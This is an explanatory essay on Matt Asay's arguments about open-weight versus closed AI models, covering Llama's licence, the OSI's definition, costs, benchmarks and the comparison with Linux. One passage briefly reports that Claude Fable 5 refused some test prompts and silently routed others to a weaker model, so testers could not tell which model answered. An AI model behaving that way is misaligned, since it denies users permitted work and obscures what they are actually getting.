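# Matt Asay on open-weight models versus closed frontier AI

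## Who is Matt Asay, and why does he say Llama's licence hardly matters?

Matt Asay is a technology executive who writes an opinion column for InfoWorld, a trade publication for software developers. Since at least 2023 he has argued about how much openness matters in artificial intelligence, meaning whether companies that build on AI models need to hold the models themselves, and on what legal terms. His early columns return to a dispute over the licence for Llama 2, a language model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released in July 2023 and called open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, said Llama 2 did not qualify. Asay agreed, but he thought the OSI was wrong to believe the label mattered much.

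Asay has a Stanford law degree with a focus on open-source licensing and is an emeritus member of the OSI's board, according to the author's note to his *The future of open source will be messy*, which InfoWorld published around the end of 2024. In 2010 he was chief operating officer of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. He later worked for Adobe, for Amazon Web Services (AWS), where he ran the open-source strategy and marketing team, and twice for the database company MongoDB. He had left AWS by the time of the July 2023 column, and he was running developer relations at MongoDB when the "messy" column appeared. By August 2025 he ran developer marketing at Oracle, according to Slashdot's *Remember the Companies Making Vital Open Source Contributions*. The Org's *Matt Asay* lists his most recent post as vice president of product marketing for Oracle's developer platform. These employers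 have some bearing on the columns, because MongoDB moved its own database in 2018 to a licence that the OSI does not accept as open source, and Oracle's cloud is one of the services through which Meta distributes Llama.

### Weights, APIs and degrees of openness

A language model is essentially a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model the size of Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, and the file can be several hundred gigabytes.

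A model is closed if its developer keeps the file private. Customers can use it only through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that someone else runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed models. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run it, though often they can't see the training data, and sometimes the licence is restrictive.

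The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires more. As Euronews (2024) summarised it, anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it, with or without changes. Developers must also supply the code and enough information about the training data for people to exercise those freedoms. They need not publish the data itself, which, as Asay points out, disappointed some of the OSI's most loyal supporters. Version 1.0 was still current when the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) came out on 1 December 2026. Few prominent models come close to meeting the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that includes the data recipe the definition requires. One of the exceptions outside that sample is OLMo, from the research institute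 AI2, which publishes the model's training data and training code along with its weights.

### What Meta's licence allows and forbids

Llama is an open-weight model that Meta has promoted as open source for years. Yet Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* doesn't answer yes or no to the question of whether Llama models are open source. It describes "a bespoke commercial license" that permits broad commercial use.

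The terms are generous for most purposes. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives anyone who accepts it a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, and modifications belong to whoever made them. A company that distributes a product containing Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". If it uses Llama or Llama's outputs to train another model and distributes that model, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred any use of their outputs to train models outside the Llama family, but Meta relaxed that rule with Llama 3.1. A licensee who sues Meta for infringement over Llama loses the licence on the day of filing, and Meta may end the agreement with anyone in breach, who must then delete the model.

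The licence's best-known term denies rights to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a Llama version came out. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta is free to refuse. The test applies only at each version's release, so a start-up that later outgrows the threshold keeps the version it has. When Llama 2 appeared, Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) listed the companies above the threshold as Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Snap and Telegram. Twitter fell below it. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison (2023) of Fortune that a capable free model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price, and that the clause would push partners "too big to sue or buy" to cooperate with Meta.

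The licence also incorporates a list of banned uses, which is less well known and arguably more restrictive. Much of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers conduct that is illegal anyway, such as fraud or trafficking. But it also bans military and nuclear applications, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. Meta's help page gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid, which the policy forbids whatever certification the company holds.

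### "Open enough"

Asay's first column on the subject, *The open source licensing war is over* (July 2023), starts with the history of software before turning to Llama. More than ten years earlier, James Governor of the analyst firm RedMonk had observed that younger developers were putting code on the sharing site GitHub without bothering about licences. Critics predicted chaos, but Asay writes that no dark age has arrived, even with millions of unlicensed repositories, and that developers have for years been choosing software that is "open enough".

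From this, Asay concludes that a licence is only a means of giving people largely unfettered access to code. He argues that open source spread because programmers could pick up good software without involving the purchasing department or, usually, the lawyers. Cloud computing made hardware similarly easy to get. If access is what people wanted all along, a licence that gives it to nearly everyone serves its purpose, even if it doesn't meet a formal definition of open source.

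Asay's evidence is a survey from his time at AWS, in which the company asked developers what they valued most in a cloud provider's open-source leadership. The top answer was that the provider "makes it easy to deploy my preferred open source software in the cloud". Contributing code to well-known projects did not make the top three. Asay gives no date, sample size or percentages, and the survey was about cloud providers, not AI models or licences. The top answer also only partly supports his argument, because although these developers put convenience first, they wanted to deploy open-source software, whose licences already let them use it.

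The column ends with Llama 2, which Asay judges open enough for "99.999% of the developer population". The later column puts the share at 99.99%. He gives no count to support either number, and both are figures of speech. Taken literally, they would be too high. If the world has 30 million programmers, 0.01% of them is 3,000 people, and Google alone employs many times that. Read as "nearly everyone", they are reasonable, because the 700 million clause affects only a handful of companies. Even those companies can reach agreements with Meta. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Llama through their clouds.

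The 2023 column also makes a serious mistake, at least in the version that survives in a blog's repost, which may not match InfoWorld's current text. It wrongly describes a ban on commercial use as the only restriction on Llama 2. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported on the day of release that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced the model for "research and commercial use". The Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023) also already had the 700 million clause, which would be pointless if all commercial use were banned. The real licence supports Asay's conclusion far better than the one the column describes, because a model closed to all commercial use would not be open enough for most working developers.

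The "messy" column describes the licence correctly. It appeared after the OSI had published its AI definition and by the first days of January 2025. Asay concedes more in it, arguing that openness does matter, or Meta would not fight for the label and OpenAI would not keep "open" in its name. He admits that he has historically been in the camp that lets the OSI decide what counts as open source. But he argues that developers care first about whether software works and is easy to get. He quotes Rowan Trollope, chief executive of the database company Redis, as saying that the average developer looks for capability, and he notes that AWS won its early lead in the cloud through better services, not its open-source credentials. He calls the 700 million clause "a meaningless footnote" for nearly all Llama developers.

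He then adds a fairness argument that the first column lacked. He argues that the OSI's definition, written for packaged software, has not kept up with cloud computing, and that the big cloud companies took a great deal from open-source projects while giving little back. Meta leads in AI and does not want its own work used that way. Asay finds it hard to blame Meta for this, and he sees no reason why one non-profit should police the term "open source" in a field where Meta is the expert.

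### The OSI's reply

Asay and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) agree on more than their tone suggests. Asay accepts that Llama is not open source by the OSI's definition. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its first response to Llama 2, the OSI said it did not question Meta's wish to limit competitors' use. It objected to Meta's use of the name "open source", writing that Meta was confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The licence breaks two of the ten points in the Open Source Definition for software: point 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour.

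Asay and the OSI disagree most about people whom the restrictions do not affect today. Asay counts those currently shut out and finds almost none. The OSI argues that nobody can make that count in advance. Linux ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its licence did not restrict what people could use it for. This is a good answer to Asay's "footnote" remark, which is only about the size clause. Suppose a small firm builds a maintenance assistant on Llama, and its best customer then wants the assistant to help run a power station. The firm has nowhere near 700 million users, but it still has a licensing problem. Few developers will have that problem, but Asay's count does not include them.

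Asay also maintains that AI has no settled definition of open source. That is fair about training data, on which even supporters of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) disagree, but it does not help Llama. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a later reply about the Llama 3 models, the OSI points out that the licence already fails the older test for software and the basic freedom to use a program for any purpose, so the AI definition can be set aside entirely.

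### Europe

One complaint in the same reply is that newer licences exclude "any persons in the European Union". This overstates a real restriction, which covers only multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text. For these, Meta's use policy withholds the licence from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies whose principal place of business is there. A software firm based in Berlin or Lyon therefore may not build a product with such a model. An American company may, with its European staff working on it, and may sell the product to consumers in Europe.

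The exclusion is the hardest fact to reconcile with "open enough". Meta introduced it with Llama 3.2. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives the release date as 25 September 2024, before the "messy" column came out, but the column does not mention the exclusion. All Llama 4 models take images as well as text, so the exclusion covers all of them. Software companies based in the European Union amount to far more than one developer in ten thousand, and the clause denies them the access that Asay says developers care about.

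European law also gives the disputed "open source" label practical value. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its articles on prohibited practices or transparency. The exception for general-purpose models is narrower. According to DailyAI's *Open Source Initiative disagrees with Meta on 'open' AI*, openly licensed models are excused from some transparency duties, but their developers must still publish a summary of the training content. In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source because of the EU AI act*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found it credible that Meta calls Llama open source partly for this reason. He also passed on an objection from RedMonk's Stephen O'Grady that Meta was already stretching the term in 2017, long before the Act existed, with a custom licence for its React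 software.

We can only guess at Meta's motive, but we can check the Act's text to see whether Llama would qualify. Recital 102, which Willison quotes, describes a licence that lets users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the model, as long as they credit the provider and keep comparable terms. Llama's attribution rules fit that description, but its size threshold, banned uses and exclusion of European developers do not, and Meta would have a hard time arguing otherwise. *The open source licensing war is over* closes by saying that whether Llama 2 is open source "doesn't really matter". That may be true for a programmer choosing a tool, but a regulator has to decide whether it is open source.

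### Which licences the leading models carry now

Llama is no longer central to the dispute. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. An OSI-approved licence on Llama would not have prevented that, since such a licence covers only what a company has already released. By then, most other developers of open-weight models had settled on Apache 2.0 or MIT. These standard, OSI-approved software licences allow any use by anyone and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) found in September that the exceptions include some of the largest models.

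| Model | Developer | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google | Apache 2.0 | AI Central, mid-2026 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | AI Central, mid-2026 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | MIT | AI Central, mid-2026 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters | Alibaba | Apache | RedMonk, September 2026 |
| Qwen 3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | Alibaba | Custom, restricts commercial use | RedMonk, September 2026 |
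| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Custom, stricter than its predecessor K2 | RedMonk, September 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Apache announced, weights still to come | RedMonk, September 2026 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Custom community licence | Meta, April 2025 |

Even a standard licence may have uncertain legal force, because open-source licences depend on copyright and RedMonk notes that no court has settled whether copyright covers weights. The Linux Foundation has written a licence for models, OpenMDW-1.1, which already covers 19 NVIDIA models. It submitted the licence to the OSI in August 2026, and after more than ninety messages of debate, RedMonk was not sure the OSI would approve it.

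Usage figures give some support to Asay's claim that the licence hardly matters to developers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, and interprets this as a sign that developers want to meet the community's expectations. But the other half are heavily used without one. Surveys have not settled whether developers care about licences. Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what stands in the way of using open models, but did not list licence terms as a possible answer. The nearest option, "security, privacy, or compliance concerns", drew 26%, just behind the cost of computing at 27%.

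## What does a company gain from open weights, and what does it pay?

By November 2025 Asay had turned from licences to putting AI to use. In his InfoWorld column that month, *AI is all about inference now*, he argues that enterprises' problem is data and deployment, not models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Most companies never train a model from scratch, so they pay for inference.

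If Asay is right, a somewhat better model will do little for a company whose records are scattered or whose staff have no way to use the output. The company can then choose among the models that can do the job based on price, control, and how far it can adapt them to its own data. Lorica (2026), who admits a bias toward open source, concludes in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* that open models only have to be good enough.

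Asay's view that deployment is the hard part suits his employer, Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services, but Mozilla's survey of developers supports it. Only 17% named poor model performance as an obstacle to using open models, while 24% named maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. The survey also found that open models reach production 12 points less often than closed ones, a gap that Mozilla, itself a promoter of open source, blames on tooling. If Asay is right, his premise can also support choosing a closed model that arrives already hosted and supported, since that leaves the buyer less of the deployment work.

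### How far behind open models are, and how much cheaper

Whether an open-weight model is good enough depends partly on the open-closed lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. He counts the days from an open-weight model back to the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat its score.

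On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier releases show no clear trend. Llama 3.1's largest version was 71 days behind at launch, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores sooner with private models.

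Mozilla's September report arrives at about 4.4 months by another route. It uses data from METR, a research group that estimates how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models did, and the closed figure was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models needed to grow by that factor:

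5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla adds that open and closed models could both handle tasks under eight hours, but neither could handle tasks over twelve. Those limits are out of date, since the closed model behind the twelve-hour figure was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic now sells Opus 5.5. The lag is fairly close to other estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that Mozilla cites, puts it at about four months.

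Prices vary much more, depending on which models one compares. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30%. Nagle and Yue, whose research MIT Sloan summarised, studied what customers paid on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Open models averaged $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86, a saving of about 87%. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page, puts open models two to five months behind closed ones at a tenth of the cost. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in the answer. The prices shown beside that headline are for two models that are not closely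 matched, GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50.

### Paying by the token or buying the machines

These are mostly prices for models that someone else runs. A company that downloads the weights pays no price per token, but it has to pay for hardware and staff whether or not anyone uses the model. Let F be that fixed cost per month, v the company's own running cost per million tokens, and p the price per million tokens that a supplier would charge. Owning becomes cheaper above a monthly volume, in millions of tokens, of

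V* = F / (p − v)

The formula can use either a closed model's price or the price of renting the same open-weight model, and the results can differ widely. Ergo costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written on Amazon's cloud, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. If a company's software reads three tokens for each one it writes, the average price per million tokens is $1.50 for Ergo and $8 for Opus.

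Suppose, for illustration, that the machines and the people to run them cost $60,000 a month and other running costs are negligible. Owning is then cheaper than Opus above 7.5 billion tokens a month, but cheaper than renting Ergo only above 40 billion, or about 15,000 tokens every second, day and night. If the machines can't keep up that rate, owning them will never be cheaper than renting Ergo. If staff use them only during a 40-hour week, they sit idle three quarters of the time, and each token costs about four times what it would at full use. Discounts raise the break-even volume further. Both models are much cheaper when they reread text from an earlier request, at $0.03 per million tokens for Ergo and $0.20 for Opus, according to *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026).

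The hardware needed to run an open-weight model is also easy to underestimate. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and Aleinikov puts the download at 626 gigabytes in its most compressed form and 2.22 terabytes in full, which requires a cluster of specialised processors. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easily other companies will run it at first, since Amazon optimised it for its own chips. Companies that choose cheaper hardware have to use a weaker model. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 below.

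Running an open-weight model also takes staff time. *Your AI bill is a tax on scale*, from Lorica's newsletter Gradient Flow, lists the work that a closed supplier normally handles and the owner of an open-weight model must take over, including monitoring, access control, logging, and a fallback for outages. The security work continues after installation, because someone has to keep patching the software around the model and checking who can reach it.

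Renting is therefore the sensible way for most companies to use an open-weight model. A hosting company runs the model, spreads the cost of the machines over many customers, and charges each customer only for what it uses. Amazon's Bedrock service already offers more than 100 open-weight models this way. Competition should hold prices down, because any host can offer the same model if the licence allows it. Ergo's licence, however, requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Amazon first.

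The formula may also help explain why businesses still favour closed models when open ones cost so much less. IWB Blog's *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) suggests that the reason is less the models' merits than how far along companies are in adopting AI. A company that is still experimenting uses few tokens, so even a large saving per token comes to little money, and the staff time needed to switch could easily cost more.

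### When the cheaper model fails more often

The price per token doesn't account for the quality of the answers. Figures from Amazon's launch of Ergo on 1 December 2026 can be used to work out how much quality matters. On AI SWE, a set of software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training data, Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% at the first attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per attempt at a task.

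Amazon's launch page compares that cost only with Kimi K3.1 Pro's, which is $1.58. Amazon's cloud division claims that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). That would put Opus at about $14 per task. Ergo's list prices are between a seventh and a quarter of Opus's, so if Amazon used list prices, Opus must also have used more tokens.

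Set the cost of one Opus attempt at 1, and let h be the cost of dealing with a failure, mostly the time of whoever finds and fixes it. The expected cost per task is

Ergo: 0.1 + 0.35h

Opus: 1 + 0.15h

Ergo is cheaper as long as 0.2h is less than 0.9, which means h is below 4.5. At $14 per Opus attempt, that is about $63, or 38 minutes of work by an engineer who costs the company $100 an hour. Plenty of failed coding tasks take longer than that to fix, so a model at a tenth of the price can easily cost more overall.

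A company can also use both models, giving every task to Ergo first and passing only the failures to Opus. The attempts then cost 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 on average. A task fails for good only if both models fail it, which can't happen more often than Opus failing alone. So whatever h is, this costs less than using Opus for everything if the company can reliably check Ergo's answer for less than 0.55, or roughly $7.75 a task. Software with thorough automatic tests may meet that condition, but a contract review probably won't, because a lawyer has to read the result.

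The example also depends on the difficulty of the work. All the scores below come from Amazon's launch page, which includes some results from independent leaderboards.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's internal tasks) | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 65.2 |
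| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 |

Ergo matches or slightly beats Opus on the first two tests, and at Ergo's lower price there is no reason to pay for Opus on that work. On the last test, Opus passes three times as many tasks. If the cost ratio on that test were still one to ten, Ergo would be cheaper only for h below about 2.3. A single figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones averages over differences like these. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicted such a split, with closed models keeping the strongest coding and knowledge work.

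It is harder to say how much of a company's work resembles the top of the table. In Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building platform Anything, says "most agent work isn't hard". Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, says open-weight and frontier models are almost equally accurate on enterprise tasks. Both run companies that build products on AI models, and Pandey was citing a benchmark DevRev created.

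In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien tested both models on ordinary work, using the same podcast transcript to produce titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus $1.04, so the saving was three- to fivefold, not tenfold. Opus returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, followed the requested format more closely, and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien judged these advantages worth the higher price for this job, yet plans to publish the next episodes with Ergo. One transcript is not much evidence, but it shows the kind of shortfall that a pass rate does not capture.

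### Control over data, versions and terms

Some companies run a model themselves to keep their data in house. *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) describes businesses that accept both a weaker model and a higher bill to do so. With a closed model, every prompt goes to the developer, including any customer records or source code in it, and with a rented open-weight model it goes to the host. Only a company that runs the model on its own machines keeps the data to itself. Closed suppliers can promise by contract not to retain prompts, which will be enough for many buyers. Mozilla lists such terms, along with security and health-privacy compliance, among the things these suppliers package by default.

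A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Customers of a closed model have no such assurance, as users of Claude Fable 5 found in 2026. According to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the model refused some test prompts and routed others to the less capable Opus 4.8, so even professional testers could not readily tell which one they were getting. Some testers withheld prompts because of a new data-retention policy. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models. It has since released successors, but a business with a product built on Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement at short notice. Tunguz (2026), in *The Great Segmentation*, adds that rationing by the labs and export limits now determine who may run the strongest models.

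Suppliers of open-weight models can change their terms too. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. But DeepSeek's customers could switch to another host with the same weights or run them themselves. Open weights therefore have some value even to a company that only rents access to models, because its supplier knows it can leave.

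Leaving a closed supplier may not be very hard either. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach notes that almost every provider now accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and that a company can set up access to hundreds of models in under five minutes. This weakens the lock-in argument for open weights, but only connecting to a new model is this easy. Bien's prompt worked on both models and still produced different results. A company with hundreds of prompts would have to test them all again before switching, whether the new model was open or closed. With a downloaded model, the company can choose when to do this, but a model that stays fixed for a year will miss a year of improvements.

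### Adapting a model to private data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A company might collect several thousand past support requests, with the replies its best staff wrote, and train the model on them. This adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to write similar replies. Fine-tuning mostly improves behaviour, such as following the company's format or sorting cases by its rules, and it can let a small, cheap model do a narrow job well.

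Facts that change weekly are better kept outside the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This works equally well with a closed model, so a company that mainly wants answers from its own files gains little here from open weights.

Some closed suppliers also sell fine-tuning, but they decide how much a customer can change. Amazon argues that such customisation is superficial. It also warns that training an open-weight model further without mixing in the original training data can damage basic skills such as following instructions. Amazon was advertising Nova Forge, a service that sells access to partly trained models and curated data, so it had a reason to stress both problems. The second is still a difficulty for Asay's view that Llama is "open enough", because a company that wants to retrain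 a model deeply may need the original training data, which most open-weight developers keep back and even a generous licence for the weights does not provide.

A company also has to repeat its fine-tuning, or at least test it again, whenever it moves to a new base model, and better ones now appear every few months. Fine-tuning requires clean, relevant examples too, so a company with the data problem Asay describes would have to fix that first. The businesses his column is about are therefore the least ready to benefit from this advantage of open weights.

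## Will open models win as Linux did?

Linux started in 1991 as a student's hobby and now runs most of the world's servers. Many supporters of open models expect AI to go the same way. Lorica, who watched Linux displace the Solaris operating system, suspects that open models will do something similar to closed ones. Asay doubted in 2022 that open code was of much use in AI. In April 2025 he announced that open models were repeating Linux's rise, but by about the end of that year he was calling the belief that openness must win "mostly wrong".

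### Code that few can run

Asay's July 2022 column *Open source isn't working for AI*, reposted on Gotchamobi, starts from an argument he lost in 2006. He had criticised Google and Yahoo for holding back their code. Chris DiBona of Google and Jeremy Zawodny of Yahoo replied that they could publish it all, but nobody else could run it at the scale it was built for.

Asay saw the same problem in OPT-175B, a language model that Facebook had just released. He relied on the technology writer Mike Loukides, who pointed out that people could download the source code but lacked the hardware to train the model. Even Google and OpenAI probably couldn't reproduce it, because Facebook had tied it so closely to its own infrastructure. Loukides proposed giving outside researchers free access through public APIs instead, and Asay thought that might work.

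In this column Asay treats rebuilding a model and using it as one thing, but open weights have since separated them. Outsiders can't rebuild Kimi, but any host with enough machines can run it, and any company can rent it from that host. An API like the one Loukides wanted would let researchers query a model but not change it or keep a copy. Asay was still right about rebuilding, which matters for the Linux comparison.

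He also argued, and later repeated, that open source is "inherently selfish". Google released TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to draw work onto its cloud. It released Kubernetes, which makes software easier to move between clouds, to win customers from rivals.

### The DeepSeek column

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of an impressive model at Christmas 2024. Thirty-three days later, as RedMonk recounts, investors briefly cut the chipmaker NVIDIA's value by more than half a trillion dollars. In April 2025 Asay argued that DeepSeek had become a movement, in a column quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement...'*. He wrote that tens of thousands of developers were tuning and extending the models in ways that no single company could manage, and that companies clinging to closed models, OpenAI above all, were "attempting to dam an ocean".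 He thought Linux had won because it captivated developers, who then contributed to it, and that the same thing was now happening much faster.

Asay cited two projects as evidence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched OpenSeek, which aimed to build on DeepSeek's models and surpass them by bringing together open-source developers around the world to improve the algorithms, data and systems. Hugging Face set out to rebuild DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in public. Asay called this reverse engineering, but a Slashdot reader noted that Hugging Face was building a new model with methods DeepSeek had already published.

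In May 2025 Hugging Face completed the first of its project's three steps by publishing a set of R1's worked solutions and a recipe for training a small model on them. This reproduced one of the small models derived from R1, but not R1 itself. OpenSeek has not produced a leading model either. The leading open-weight models in late 2026 come from companies that each trained their own, mainly Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Amazon. Asay expected volunteers and research institutes to outpace the companies. They haven't, though they have done useful work around the companies' models.

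### A layer on which nobody wants to compete

In his InfoWorld column *How much will openness matter to AI?*, Asay later gave a different account of Linux. He wrote that open source wins once the software is "infrastructure that everyone needs but no one wants to compete on", not because it is morally superior or because many people check the code. The column had probably appeared by 15 December 2025, when Okoone's *Openness in AI won’t replicate past open-source triumphs* made much the same argument.

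Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million a year on their own operating system, and customers don't choose between the companies based on it. If they split the cost of one shared system instead, each pays $10 million and loses no customers. According to Asay, this is why Google, Facebook and Amazon put resources into Linux. They shared the cost of "the boring stuff" and competed on search, social networks and cloud services, where scale and data gave them an advantage.

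According to a summary on the site Briefly, the InfoWorld column predicts that open models will become the shared base for AI, while the money goes to private layers above it: guardrails, which are checks on what a model may take in or put out; agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in many steps; and data that nobody else has.

Asay still expects the base to be open, as he did in the DeepSeek column. But he now credits companies saving money rather than enthusiastic developers, and he has dropped the idea that closed companies are doomed. He thinks they can do very well if they sell the right layer. This is a real change in his argument, and it brings him back to the selfish open source he described in 2022.

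The difficulty is that companies want to compete on models, whereas an operating system kernel stopped being a reason to choose one supplier over another. Models may reach that point first for routine work. According to Communications of the ACM, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted in June 2023 that private models would always stay ahead of open ones and that the gap might grow. The gap is now a matter of months, but it has not closed, and customers pay a great deal for the abilities that only closed models have. RedMonk estimates that open models took until somewhere between April and August 2026 to match the closed models that had changed the industry in November 2025. The abilities that were worth competing over that autumn are now cheap and widely available, and the labs are competing over newer ones.

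### Why weights don't accumulate as code does

Slashdot readers raised several objections to the comparison in 2025. One wrote that putting weights and a paper on Hugging Face does not make a model open source, and asked for models that people could reproduce. The same reader doubted that a loosely organised group could improve a model too large for most teams to run. Another replied that the first versions of Linux were also weak compared with commercial systems, and that Linux took thirty years to overtake them.

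The stronger objection is that improvements to open models don't accumulate as improvements to Linux do. A programmer who finds a fault in the Linux kernel writes a patch, a change to a few lines of code. Maintainers read, test and merge it, and later versions build on it, so a company that fixes the kernel for its own servers fixes it for everyone. Fine-tuning changes a huge number of weights, and no maintainer can read the result to see what each change does. Developers can blend models tuned from the same base, but they can't carry the blend over to a newly trained base, because its weights are different.

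*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further to make Harvey Tenet, which Harvey says beats both K3 and American frontier models on complex legal tasks. Moonshot cannot merge that work into its next model the way it could merge a software patch. It would have to repeat the training with Harvey's data, which Harvey has good reason to keep to itself. The coding company Cursor built on an earlier Kimi and had to pay for the additional training, which made up about three quarters of the total compute, according to a Cursor executive cited in Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*.

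Both cases fit Asay's third column well, since the valuable additions stay private, but they fit his DeepSeek column badly. Few businesses adapt models this way. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), a survey for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that the share of AI developers who do further training rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and that 91% of those depend on an outside partner.

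The publisher Tim O'Reilly gives a different reason for the success of Linux and of Apache, the web server that beat Netscape's and Microsoft's. Both had a small core with standard connections, so people could extend them without asking permission. OpenOffice was also open source, but it was one large block and never attracted much of a community. On this view open weights are only "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. Addy Osmani, who runs a conference with O'Reilly, says almost none of the people he works with touch the weights, but they constantly rewrite the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory.

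This suggests that Asay may be right about the mechanism but wrong about which layer of AI software it applies to. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, is much more like the Linux kernel than any model is. Anthropic created it, but every supplier needs something like it, and a foundation within the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Asay also expects agent software to stay private, but some of it is shared through open-source harnesses such as Goose and Pi.

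O'Reilly also repeats the developer Drew Breunig's warning that closed labs are moving more of their products' behaviour out of editable software and into the weights. If that continues, there may be no clear boundary between a shared base and the private layers above it. A lab that sells the model, its guardrails and an agent together has little reason to share any of them.

### Share of use and share of revenue

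Businesses were slow to join the movement Asay announced. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that open models' share of business AI workloads had fallen from 19% to 13% by mid-2025, a few months after his DeepSeek column. Their share of use has since recovered, but their share of revenue has not.

In November 2026, Menlo's *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* put worldwide business spending on AI at $177 billion a year. Menlo surveyed about 400 American decision-makers. It has invested in Anthropic, so it stands to gain if closed models do well. Yue Chupeng (2026) reports in China's *National Business Daily* that open models handled 19% of US businesses' tokens in September, up from 11% a year earlier, while their share of model spending fell from 6% to 4%.

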